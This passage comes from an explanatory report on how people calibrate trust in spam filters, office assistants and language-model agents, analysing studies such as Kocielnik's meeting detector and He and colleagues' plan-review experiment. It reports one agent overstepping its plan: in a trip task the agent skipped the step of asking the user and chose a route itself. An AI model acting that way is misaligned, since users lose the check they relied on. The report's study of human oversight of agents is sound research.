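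### Whether deletion would have been safe

Cramer and colleagues did not measure how often the participants' filters were wrong, so we can't tell whether an average trust rating of 3.15 was too low. Tests of other filters from about the same time give some idea of how accurate filters could be. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam ran eleven variants of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person had received between August 2003 and March 2004. They concluded that such filters could remove 98 per cent of spam while losing 0.1 per cent of legitimate mail.

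At these error rates, a filter handling the average participant's mail would catch about 25.5 spam messages a day and one legitimate message every 56 days, so about one in 1,400 caught messages would be legitimate. If the user needs one second to glance at each message in the junk folder, finding the legitimate one takes about 24 minutes, spread over eight weeks. Checking is worthwhile only if losing that message would be worse than spending those 24 minutes.

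By this estimate, the man whose correspondents would write again was right to let his filter delete messages, and the people waiting to hear from new clients were right not to allow this. The lack of a clear link between trust and delegation therefore does not by itself show poor calibration.

The estimate probably overstates how well the participants' filters worked. Cormack and Lynam gave each filter the correct classification as it worked through the messages, and few users would do this as consistently. However, they thought the messages a filter was likely to lose might be less critical than most.

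### Training that did not lead to delegation

Many participants put effort into training their filters, and some imported collections of old spam for the filter to learn from. Cramer and colleagues compared 25 people who had trained or corrected their Thunderbird filter, or had added rules to the server filter, with 22 who had not. The first group trusted the training process more, with a median rating of 5 against 3.5. The researchers found no such difference in trust in the filter itself, and no sign that people who corrected their filters were more willing to let them move or delete mail.

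The difference in trust in training is less certain than it looks. Its p value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, which researchers would not normally call significant. The two groups also total 47 people, but the same article reports only 43 participants. The total would fit the 48 participants in the 2007 chapter. With groups of 25 and 22, the published test statistic (U = 118.5) would give a p value below 0.001. Either the test covered fewer people, perhaps because some skipped the questions about training, or one of the numbers is wrong.

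If the difference is real, it has at least two possible causes. In the interviews, participants said that training increased their trust because they could see the filter improve. But people who already believed a filter could learn would also have been more likely to train it, and Cramer and colleagues lean towards this explanation.

One likely reason people didn't let their filter do more, even after they saw it improve, is that they couldn't easily see whether it was catching fewer legitimate messages. Spam that gets past a filter appears in the inbox, so users soon notice when there is less of it. They see a legitimate message that the filter has caught only if they look for it. Training could therefore convince them that the filter misses less spam without their learning much about the risk that it would delete legitimate mail.

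A filter that labels mail more accurately saves its user time even if it never deletes anything, so the 2007 chapter goes too far in its harsher view that training was mainly an effort for people and that they did not benefit from what the filter could do. Mojdeh (2012), in a doctoral thesis on reducing the need for user input, writes that earlier studies had shown that personal spam filters work better than others but need extensive training, which may be a burden. Whether the training was worth the participants' time depends on how much more accurate their filters became, which the researchers didn't measure.

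### Filters that people did not know about

Among participants with an active Thunderbird filter, 29 per cent (seven or eight people, depending on which of the article's counts is right) did not know it was on. Everyone with the server filter knew about it. The researchers' observations suggest that the difference was due to the display, since people noticed a warning in the subject line more reliably than an icon in the message list.

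People who don't know they have a filter still rely on it, though they can't have a well-founded opinion of it. If the filter only labels mail, this does little harm, because every message stays in the inbox. If it moves mail, they may lose messages and not know where to look. Their questionnaire answers are also hard to interpret. Someone with both filters who had noticed only the one on the server presumably rated that one, which would make the ratings of different filters look more alike than they should.

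Other participants, by contrast, suspected that "invisible filters" they did not know of were deleting messages before they could intervene. Participants also often described settings that differed from the ones the researchers found on their computers. Some people were therefore giving a filter more power than they realised or intended, and others may have been worrying about filters that did not exist.

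More information about a filter's decisions might help. *Dealing with spam* (2008), a study of how people understand spam filters, found that users of a simulated email program welcomed details of how the filter had assessed each message. But participants in the Amsterdam museum study ignored the "why?" button, so people may overlook such details in daily use even if they like them in a demonstration.

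Thunderbird still turns its junk filter on by default. Mozilla's current help page, *Thunderbird and Junk / Spam Messages*, sensibly advises people to check the junk folder daily or weekly for good messages, but this only helps people who know the filter exists.

### How people taught the filter the wrong thing

Even people who knew about the filter made mistakes when training it. Some mistook the junk button for a delete button and used it to delete legitimate mail they no longer needed. One woman didn't realize she was training the filter to treat similar mail as spam.

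A simplified example shows how quickly marking legitimate mail as junk can damage a filter. Suppose a filter has learned from 100 junk messages, two of which contain the word "booking", and 100 good ones, 18 of which contain it. The word is nine times as common in good mail, so it counts strongly in a message's favour. The owner then uses the junk button to clear away 20 old booking confirmations that were not among those examples. Now 22 of 120 junk messages contain "booking", or about 18 per cent, the same as for good mail, so the word no longer counts for or against a message. After another 20 confirmations, the share in junk mail reaches 30 per cent, and the word counts against the next flight notice that contains it.

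The owner would see nothing wrong at the time, because each confirmation disappears as expected if the filter is set to move junk. Later she might blame the filter for being unreliable. She would be right to trust it less, but would not know that she had caused the problem or how to fix it. People can also make the reverse mistake. Mozilla warns that deleting a message does not train the filter, so someone who deletes spam every day teaches it nothing.

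Another participant knew that the filter could learn, but not that it learned from examples. This person found a menu for writing explicit rules and added one for "Viagra", another for "V-I-A-G-R-A" and so on, while wondering why the program was so unfriendly. The participant was in effect building a rule-based filter by hand, although the program could have learned the pattern from a few clicks.

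Even people who understood the buttons sometimes deliberately left spam unmarked because it closely resembled legitimate mail and they did not want to confuse the filter. Cramer and colleagues point out that, ironically, these messages would have taught it the most. A filter learns little from another advertisement for pills if it already recognises them, but a fake booking confirmation helps it distinguish spam from similar legitimate mail and avoid the subtle errors these people were worried about.

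Their worry had some basis. If the owner in the example had marked one fake confirmation as junk before making any mistakes, "booking" would have appeared in 3 of 101 junk messages instead of 2 of 100. The word would then have been about six times as common in good mail as in junk, rather than nine times, and real confirmations would have been slightly less protected from the filter. But the filter would also have begun to associate junk with words found only in the fake, such as "verify" or "password". Marking a few real confirmations as good would have restored the protection.

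Cramer and colleagues propose that filters let people directly point out the legitimate messages they fear the filter will catch. Thunderbird users can now partly do this by marking ordinary mail as "not junk", which Mozilla recommends doing regularly. But the button appears only on messages the filter has already marked as junk. For any other message, people have to know the keyboard shortcut, and Thunderbird doesn't show them afterwards that they have used it.

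## What users expect from an imperfect office assistant

Users of a mail filter can learn what to expect by watching it do its one job. An office assistant that files documents, prepares meetings and keeps a calendar may be good at one task and poor at the next, and people often form an opinion of it before they have seen much of either. Researchers asked testers of CALO, a large learning assistant, in interviews what made them trust it. A later experiment with an assistant that was wrong half the time varied the kind of mistake it made and what people learned about it beforehand.

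### What testers wanted from CALO

CALO, short for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes", was a project that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded from 2003 to 2008. The research institute SRI International combined the work of more than 300 researchers, including some at Oregon State University, where Stumpf and colleagues tested their email sorters. Apple's assistant Siri grew out of the project.

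CALO used its owner's email, appointments, web pages and files to learn which people and documents belonged to each project. It could rank incoming information by importance, help prepare a presentation, transcribe a meeting and list the tasks people had agreed to do. It also learned when its owner preferred to hold meetings and could handle routine jobs such as travel authorisations.

Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, interviewed CALO's test users and identified eight themes that affected their trust. One was that users wanted to know where a conclusion came from. The source was harder to show in CALO than in a mail filter, because CALO combined knowledge people had entered with knowledge it had learned, and reasoned from both in several ways. Suppose it listed a former colleague as a member of a project. The cause might be an old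 web page, a misclassified email, or a rule that everyone on a certain mailing list belongs to the project. A bad rule would matter more than an outdated page, because it could make the whole membership list wrong instead of one name.

Users also wanted to verify what CALO did, and they wanted it to gain autonomy gradually. Maxims had offered something similar with separate thresholds for each kind of mail action, but an assistant with as many functions as CALO would need many more thresholds.

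Glass and colleagues concluded from interviews that explanations could address most of the concerns users raised. However, people do not always use the explanations they say they want, as happened with the "why?" button in the Amsterdam museum study.

The interviews also examined what influenced users' trust, not whether that trust was deserved. Every year, after a user had worked with CALO for some time, evaluators measured its performance with a test of 153 questions, mostly about what it had learned of that user's working life. Comparing scores like these with users' trust in each function would have been a good test of calibration.

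### Two assistants that were right half the time

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested a much simpler assistant. It worked inside a copy of Microsoft Outlook's web page and highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut that put the meeting in the calendar with the date and time already filled in. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to notice it and enter the details by hand. Horvitz's LookOut had done a similar job twenty years earlier.

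In pretests, people expected the assistant to be right about 75 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted it to fall short of that expectation, so they set its accuracy at 50 per cent. They fixed its decisions in advance for 20 messages from the Enron collection and made two versions. The high-recall version missed few requests but raised many false alarms, and the high-precision version did the reverse.

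| | High-recall version | High-precision version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other messages highlighted by mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Other messages correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Recall (share of requests highlighted) | 5 of 7 (71.4%) | 5 of 13 (38.5%) |
| Precision (share of highlights that were requests) | 5 of 13 (38.5%) | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |

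Both versions leave the user ten mistakes to repair. The user can read a wrongly highlighted sentence and ignore it, but has to find a missed request and schedule the meeting manually. If a false alarm takes 2 seconds to handle and a miss takes 30, the user spends 8 × 2 + 2 × 30 = 76 seconds on mistakes with the high-recall version and 2 × 2 + 8 × 30 = 244 seconds with the high-precision version.

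More generally, if a false alarm takes the user f seconds to deal with and a miss takes m seconds, the high-precision version uses 6(m − f) more seconds of the user's time, so it is the worse choice whenever a miss takes longer than a false alarm. The result would change if the assistant booked meetings without asking. A false alarm would then create an unrequested meeting, which might take a minute to find and cancel. With f at 60 seconds and m still at 30, the high-recall version uses 540 seconds and the high-precision version 360. An assistant tuned to suggest meetings may therefore be badly tuned for booking them, even though its accuracy is the same.

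The comparison is also flawed because the two groups cannot have worked through the same messages with the same correct answers. According to the published counts, one mailbox contained seven meeting requests and the other 13. People with the high-precision version had almost twice as many meetings to schedule, which may have made their assistant seem less useful.

A fairer test would give both groups the same mailbox, for example one with ten requests and ten other messages. A version with eight false alarms and two misses would find eight requests, while one with two false alarms and eight misses would find only two. Both would classify ten of the 20 messages correctly. The high-recall version would probably look better in this test too, because it would offer more useful shortcuts.

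### Which version people preferred

Kocielnik and colleagues recruited 400 people through an internal crowdsourcing platform and analysed the answers of the 325 who passed the attention checks. Of these, 158 used the high-recall version and 167 used the high-precision version. Each person had to deal with all 20 messages.

People accepted the high-recall version more, with an average acceptance score of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, against 5.12 for the high-precision version. The score combined five answers, including whether people would use the assistant, recommend it to others, or find it annoying. The researchers had predicted the opposite, in line with a common belief among practitioners that false alarms annoy people more than misses do. They attribute the result to how little effort it takes to ignore a highlight.

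Users also thought the high-recall version was more accurate. Before the task, both groups expected the assistant to be right about 75 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the average estimate was 71 per cent for the high-recall version and between 57 and 58 per cent for the other. The true figure was 50 per cent, so both estimates were too high, especially the one for the version people liked better.

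The wording of the question complicates this comparison. The scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting", so participants could reasonably have read it as a question about recall. If so, users of the high-recall version were almost exactly right (71 per cent against a true 71.4), while users of the high-precision version overestimated recall by 19 points. The experiment clearly shows that the type of error affects people's impressions, but it doesn't show which group was better calibrated.

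The result also depends on how people encountered the errors. The task required them to handle every message, so they had good reason to notice missed requests. At work, someone who relies on the highlights might skim past the other messages and never learn that one contained an invitation. The high-precision version could then seem excellent, because that person would see its two false alarms but not most of its eight misses. Spam filters are hard to judge for the same reason, since users never see some of the legitimate mail they block.

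In another experiment, people judged software to be less accurate when its mistakes were easier to notice. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, asked 225 people to check whether software had correctly labelled 30 sentences as descriptions of a jacket or a laptop. For three of the five groups, the software made eight mistakes, so it was 73 per cent accurate. The group that saw all eight mistakes on easy sentences estimated its accuracy at 66 per cent. The estimate was 73 per cent when the mistakes were on difficult sentences, and 78 per cent when they were on sentences that could have described either product.

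Participants said they tended to agree with the software when in doubt. When its mistakes fell on the ambiguous sentences, it was right only two times out of ten on those sentences, yet people agreed with it 67 per cent of the time. Agreeing is reasonable for a sentence such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", but it means that users can think well of an assistant because they cannot detect its mistakes. Users could also miss a mistake about an email that says "we should catch up soon", because they may not know whether the sender wants a meeting.

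People may also change their opinion of an assistant without much change in how they use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a generative AI tool made errors on either easier or harder tasks. The study found evidence that this affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but no significant overall effect on how much they relied on it.

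People also don't necessarily work out what an assistant's silence implies. The high-precision version highlights fewer doubtful sentences than the high-recall version, so its highlights are more likely to be right. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested a similar inference with an AI system that sometimes refused to answer. It found no evidence that people took frequent refusals as a sign of stricter standards, and people rated the accuracy of the system's answers about the same however often it refused. Users may therefore need to learn separately how far to trust a highlight and the absence of one.

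### Three ways to prepare people for mistakes

Kocielnik and colleagues designed three short introductions for people to see before using the assistant. They first tested how these affected expectations with 150 people, of whom 116 passed the attention check. Participants tried a demonstration with four emails, stated their expectations, saw one or more of the introductions, and answered further questions. They did not then use the assistant for a longer task.

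The accuracy indicator was a half-filled gauge with the figure 50 per cent and a sentence explaining it. People who saw it expected the assistant to be right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who did not. Their expectations were closer to the truth, but they still overestimated the accuracy by 18 points after reading the correct figure. Perhaps they did not believe the figure, or gave more weight to the demonstration. The indicator also slightly reduced their feeling of control.

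The explanation said that the assistant checked each sentence for words related to meetings, and gave four examples, ranging from a clear meeting request to a sentence that was probably not one. In one example, the assistant likely made a mistake by classifying "Can we discuss in the morning?" as unlikely to be a request. People who saw the explanation rated their understanding at 5.90 out of 7, compared with 5.44 for those who did not. Unlike Kulesza and colleagues in their study of EluciDebug, the researchers did not test whether people who saw the explanation actually understood more.

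The third introduction was a slider for the assistant's sensitivity. Users were told that moving it left would mean fewer detections and more missed requests, and that moving it right would mean more detections and more false alarms. The slider raised people's feeling of control from 4.67 to 5.62 out of 7, and 87 per cent of those who saw it moved it.

In the main experiment, some people saw one of these introductions before the task, some saw several, and some saw none. The researchers dropped the groups that saw several from the analysis because they had started with different levels of acceptance. Across both versions of the assistant, a single introduction made no reliable difference to acceptance, which averaged 5.40 with one and 5.25 without.

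The researchers then analysed the two versions separately. For the high-precision version, acceptance was 5.23 among the 58 people who had seen an introduction and 4.56 among the 23 who had not. Satisfaction was also higher with an introduction, at 4.43 against 3.86. For the high-recall version, introductions had no significant effect, and average acceptance was somewhat lower with them. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that preparing people helps only when a system would otherwise disappoint them. That is plausible, but they split the data after finding no overall effect, and the groups were small.

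The slider seems to have helped most. Among people who used the high-precision version without an introduction, acceptance fell by 0.81 points from the start to the end of the study. With the slider it fell by 0.17, a significantly smaller drop. With the accuracy indicator it fell by 0.29, which was only weak evidence of an effect, and the explanation had no significant effect. The three introductions did not differ significantly from one another, so this ranking is uncertain.

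### Why higher acceptance may not mean better calibration

The high-precision version missed eight of 13 meeting requests whether or not users saw an introduction. A user who accepts it more after seeing the introduction may understand its limits better, or may just be more forgiving.

Someone who knows that an assistant misses many requests can still have good reason to accept it. They can read every message themselves and save time on the five requests it finds. But someone who reads only the highlighted messages, and so misses most of the requests, could give the same acceptance rating on the questionnaire.

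Moving the slider apparently changed nothing during the task, because each participant's assigned version determined which mistakes the assistant made. If people accepted the assistant more because they felt they had adjusted it, their acceptance was based on a false belief. Smith-Renner and colleagues similarly found that people trusted a sorter more when they gave it feedback, even though the sorter did not use that feedback.

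Kocielnik and colleagues cannot tell whether the introductions made users' expectations more accurate or made users more tolerant of errors. In their first study, the accuracy indicator moved expectations closer to the assistant's true accuracy, but those participants never did the task. The main experiment measured perceived accuracy after use, but the published results do not report it separately for each introduction. People with and without an introduction did the task about equally well and equally fast, so there is no sign that introductions helped people use the assistant more wisely.

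Even users who fully believed the 50 per cent accuracy figure would have known too little to decide which messages to check. In the high-precision version, eight of the 13 messages without a highlight contained a request, so users had reason to read those messages carefully. In the high-recall version, only two of the seven messages without a highlight did. Users need to know how often each kind of mistake happens, and a single accuracy figure leaves this out.

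A better test would give the same introduction to users of a weak assistant and users of a strong one. If the introduction improves calibration, people should get better at telling the two apart, and users of the weak assistant should more often check the messages it leaves unmarked. If people instead like both assistants more and check neither, the introduction has only made them more tolerant.

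Descriptions can also mislead people about a model's ability. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, asked 162 people to do three creative tasks with one of six language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page either described the model correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same company. Before the tasks, people rated the intelligence of an oversold model at 5.46 out of 7 and an undersold one at 4.79. Using the models narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not the description.

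Kocielnik and colleagues had expected deception to work less well with continued use, because people would eventually discover how good a system was. Morabito and colleagues found that people's impressions were only partly corrected after three tasks. Their results also seem to conflict with the idea that modest expectations lead to better opinions later, since people who had read the modest description still gave lower ratings at the end. This may be because the tasks differed. A missed meeting request is a definite mistake, but there is no correct answer to compare a funny acronym with, so the first impression is more likely to last.

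People also have expectations that don't come from how the assistant is introduced. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who generally trusted automation started each task with higher estimates of an AI's accuracy. It suggests that designers correct these estimates with representative demonstrations rather than assume that use will correct them. For the high-precision assistant, a representative demonstration would have to include more missed requests than successful detections, which a company selling it might be reluctant to show.

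## Reviewing an agent's plan before it acts: an experiment with 248 people

The meeting assistant that Kocielnik and colleagues tested did one small job, and users could see each suggestion next to the sentence it came from. A language-model agent can carry out a whole task with several steps. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a morning flight to Amsterdam. The software sends the goal to a large language model with a list of tools and the details each tool needs. The model writes a plan in numbered steps. It turns each step into an action by naming a tool and supplying the details, such as two cities, a date and a time of day for a flight search. The software runs that action, and the agent moves on to the next step.

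A plan lets the user read a series of actions before the agent takes any of them. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a research agent with an editable plan, hypothesizes that users could add what they know about the task and may plan better than the agent in some fields. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers plan jointly with their agents because agents left alone often fill gaps in the instructions incorrectly.

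Reviewing plans could also calibrate trust, provided that people trust good plans and doubt bad ones. He and colleagues tested whether they do.

### Who could change what

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and analysed the results of 248. Everyone worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. One group could change neither the agent's plan nor its actions (63 people), one could change only the actions (64), one only the plan (61) and one both (60). People who could change the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People who could change the actions could check each one before the agent carried it out, then approve it, ask the agent to try again, or choose a different action and fill in the details themselves.

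Each person worked through six tasks in random order. The tools were simulated, so no real money or flights were involved. The last two columns of the table cover the 63 people who could not change anything.

| Task | Risk | Starting plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | Flawed: two transactions in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | High | Flawed: no step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
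| Book a television repair | High | Flawed: a last step that matched no tool | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Low | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Low | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 81% | 6% |

In a pilot study, nine people rated the risk of ten tasks. The researchers labeled the five riskiest high-risk and the other five low-risk, then chose three from each group. All three high-risk tasks started with a flawed plan and all three low-risk tasks with a correct one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality.

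### A currency exchange that stopped halfway

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps: log in to the account and "conduct foreign exchange transactions". The second step had one group of sub-steps for buying euros and another for selling dollars.

This plan covers everything the user asked for, in a sensible order. But the software turned each main step into exactly one action, so for the second step the agent bought euros, and it finished without selling any dollars.

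People who could edit the plan could have prevented this by pressing a button that split the second step in two. The tutorial explained that each main step had to contain a single action, but only 10 per cent of those who could edit just the plan, and 13 per cent of those who could edit both the plan and the actions, ended up with both transactions.

People who checked the actions could have noticed that the agent proposed a purchase but no sale. They could not fix this at that stage, because the interface did not let them add a step or return to the plan. None of the 64 people who could change only the actions got a correct result.

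Everyone could still say that they did not trust the outcome. Among the 63 people who could change nothing, 11 per cent had distrusted the plan, and 48 per cent distrusted the outcome. The missing sale was evidently much easier to notice in the list of completed actions than in the plan.

The flaw is also odd, because a bank clerk given the same plan would have carried out both transactions. A reader could spot it only by remembering how this particular software worked. The other two flaws were similar. The credit card plan lacked a step to find the full card number when the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan ended with an unnecessary step to notify the user, and in the run that He and colleagues published, the agent sent the repair request twice. None of the plans contained a mistake that anyone could recognise from the request alone, such as a wrong amount or date.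 People might do better with mistakes of that kind.

### How the researchers scored trust

After seeing each plan, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted that executing it would give a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. A plan got 5 only if it met all the requirements and included every necessary detail. The currency plan got 2 because it combined two actions in one step, and the other two flawed plans got 3. When participants edited a plan, the researchers rated the edited version.

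As with outcomes, trust in a plan counted as calibrated if a person trusted a good plan (rated 5) or distrusted a flawed one (rated below 5).

People scored an average of 50 per cent at judging whether to trust the six original plans. Three of the plans were flawed, so trusting all six or distrusting all six would also have scored 50 per cent. People did somewhat better at judging outcomes, averaging 64 per cent. Trusting every outcome would have scored 52 per cent, because 52 per cent of them were correct.

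The score for plans doesn't quite match the question participants answered. They said whether they expected a correct outcome, but the researchers compared their answers with the quality of the plan. In the credit card task, 79 per cent of the group that couldn't change anything trusted the plan, and they all counted as miscalibrated even though the outcome was correct 78 per cent of the time. In the trip task, 81 per cent counted as calibrated for trusting a plan that led to a correct outcome only 6 per cent of the time.

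People don't look much more discerning when their trust is compared with outcomes instead. They trusted the currency plan, which never worked for this group, slightly more than the flight plan, which almost always worked.

### What editing and approving achieved

He and colleagues expected people who edited plans to have better calibrated trust in the plans and to get better results. They expected people who checked actions to have better calibrated trust in the outcome and also to get better results. The experiment did not support any of these four hypotheses.

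| Average over six tasks | No changes | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the outcome | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Correct outcomes | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

**Editing and trust in the plan.** Editing the plan significantly affected how well people calibrated their trust in it only in the alarm task, where it made calibration worse. Without editing, 94 to 97 per cent of people had calibrated trust in the plan, compared with 80 to 90 per cent with it. The researchers had thought that editing a plan, like debugging a program, would put people in a critical frame of mind, but some people had probably damaged a correct plan and then trusted their own version.

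Editing significantly lowered the average quality of the plans. It improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4 depending on the group, but made all three correct plans worse. The alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in the group that could change only the plan and to 4.8 in the group that could change both. The alarm task also had fewer correct outcomes with editing, at 75 and 82 per cent in the groups that could edit the plan, compared with 95 and 89 per cent in the groups that could not.

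**Checking actions and trust in the outcome.** The researchers found no significant difference in calibrated trust in any task for either comparison involving actions. Both comparisons excluded cases in which editing had made a plan worse.

Checking the agent's actions significantly increased the share of correct outcomes only in the trip task, where the share rose from 6 to 23 per cent among people who could not edit the plan and from 4 to 23 per cent among those who could.

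The results may slightly understate the harm from editing, because the researchers excluded as outliers four people who had produced low-quality plans for more than three of the six tasks.

By a rough calculation, asking everyone to edit would do more good than harm only if more than 54 per cent of plans were flawed. This assumes that every flawed plan resembles the one in the currency task, where editing raised the share of correct outcomes by about 11.5 percentage points, and that every correct plan resembles the one in the alarm task, where editing lowered the share by about 13.5. Editing had its clearest effects in these two tasks, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, inviting users to edit every plan probably becomes less useful as agents get better at planning.

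### Why people trusted flawed plans

In their abstract, He and colleagues warn that users can easily "mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible, using the word to mean misplaced trust rather than its usual sense of distrust. The 63 people who could not change anything trusted the flawed plans 86 per cent of the time on average and the correct ones 87 per cent.

The researchers attribute this to the plans all looking equally good. Each one had a clear structure, numbered steps and most or all of the details from the request. One participant who found the planning difficult wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Because the model produced a neat layout for every task, neatness could not help people tell the plans apart.

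Across all the tasks, trust in a plan was almost unrelated to its quality, with a correlation of only 0.06 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Trust was more strongly correlated with perceived risk, at −0.29, so people were somewhat more cautious when a task felt risky, whatever the plan was like. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and calibrated trust, but the scoring almost guarantees a high correlation when people trust nearly every plan.

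People who took part in planning were less confident in the planning stage, and people who checked actions were less confident in the execution. Calibration did not improve, because these doubts were not focused on the flawed plans and wrong results. People who took part in both stages also had a higher mental workload.

### Why checking actions helped more

He and colleagues conclude that involving users in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning. The evidence is modest, since only one task improved significantly, but there are good reasons to expect this result.

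Many errors arise only when the agent carries out the plan, so reviewing the plan cannot catch them. The agent worked from a top-rated plan in 717 cases, and the outcome was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. Nearly half of these failures came from wrong details in an action, such as a wrong option or date, and nearly all the rest occurred because the agent failed to produce a valid action.

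In the clearest example, a trip to Japan, the plan included a step in which the agent would ask the user to choose one of the proposed routes. In the published run, the agent skipped this step and chose the first route itself, although only the second fitted the request. A user who approved the plan because it included this step would have been relying on a safeguard that the agent didn't carry out.

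An action is also more specific than a plan. A mail agent's plan might include the step "delete old promotions", which sounds harmless. If the agent then lists the messages it is about to delete, the owner might spot an airline's flight notice among them.

Checking actions is still a weak protection when the user has to compare many details. In the trip task, more than three quarters of the people who could check actions ended up with a wrong outcome. They were also no better at judging the outcome than people who could not check actions. Among those who could not edit the plan, 38 per cent of people who checked actions had calibrated trust in the outcome, compared with 37 per cent of those who did not.

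Two experiments from late 2025 show the advantages and difficulties of supervising an agent while it works. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people confirmed an agent's work either at intermediate points or only at the end. Intermediate confirmation cut their time by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of them preferred it. It probably helps because a user who finds an early mistake doesn't have to redo everything that followed.

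*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Showing a plan can therefore distract people from the actions it is supposed to explain.

### An old model and pretend money

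GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when the paper appeared in 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The currency failure also depended on the rule that each step produced one action. As He and colleagues acknowledge, agents in practice can take several actions towards one goal. Such agents could include the sale, but their users would have more actions to check.

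A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but its users would also have less reason to look for the ones that remained.

The stakes were small. Participants earned £8.10 an hour and a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct outcome. People might read a plan more carefully if a mistake could cost them thousands of euros, or less carefully at the end of a working day, when nobody has paid them to review it. Records of how often people reject plans in real use are better evidence of how carefully they review them outside an experiment.

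Each person took part in a single session of about half an hour, so the study cannot show whether people learn over several weeks which plans to doubt. People who reported more experience with automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its outcomes was slightly less well calibrated (a correlation of −0.20).

### Later experiments with plans

No exact replication with a stronger model appears to have been published by mid-2026, but two related experiments tested parts of the idea. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review plans that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Participants saw the finished draft along with the plan, so they were not approving the plan in advance.

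The researchers tested whether questions about the plan would make people more careful. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

According to the abstract, the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance, which here means accepting flawed work. But the group that answered it differed significantly only from the group that considered a failed step, not from the group that just clicked the button. The simple comparison therefore does not show that asking the question was better than asking no question.

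A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, people who answered the question about assumptions had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people who just clicked the button. The flawed tasks also appeared easier to judge than the sound ones, reversing the earlier order, and open-minded thinking was linked to lower accuracy. One possible explanation is that correct and incorrect answers were swapped in the analysis. If so, the question did help, but the published paper doesn't make clear whether this happened.

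A more basic obstacle is that many people would apparently rather judge the finished work than the plan when both are available. Of the 12 other participants who were interviewed, only four read the plan first. Five concentrated on the draft, and three consulted the plan only when they needed it.

The other experiment gives more support to plans. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took problematic actions less often when the arrangement was based on a plan. But plans did not help people as much in stopping such actions once they became visible.

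This fits the currency task, where splitting one step in the plan would have prevented the error, but people who noticed it during execution could no longer fix it. So a plan can be a good place to prevent a mistake even if few people find it there. He and his colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step of the plan, so that people can see what an edit would do before the agent starts. In the currency task, the second step would then have shown only a purchase of euros.

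## Twenty students and an agent that sends email

In July 2026, Pochampally and colleagues reported a smaller study than He and colleagues', but their agent really sent an email. Twenty students gave the open-source agent OpenClaw five everyday tasks. They trusted it less with the email than with the other tasks, and most wished it had shown them the message before sending it.

### Five tasks with invented documents

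The students were all computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The researchers chose them from 64 students who answered a survey about AI tools. In that survey, 42 per cent were comfortable sharing control with a system, 33 per cent preferred to do most of the work by hand, and only 6 per cent wanted to delegate fully.

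OpenClaw had access to a test email account and to folders of invented documents, such as tuition statements, meeting notes and internship offers. No student's own files or reputation were at risk, and the students knew that the email went to a test account.

In a session of about 45 minutes, each student asked the agent to find a tuition deadline, write and send an email asking a professor for clarification, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check an assignment before submission. Everyone did the tasks in that order.

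After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. They rated how successful the agent was, how much they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, how useful it was, and how well they had understood, before it acted, what it would do. They also rated how much they wanted it to ask before acting and how much they wanted to check the result themselves. The researchers wrote the questions for the study, one per rating.

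| Task | Stakes (researchers' label) | Reversible? (researchers' label) | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
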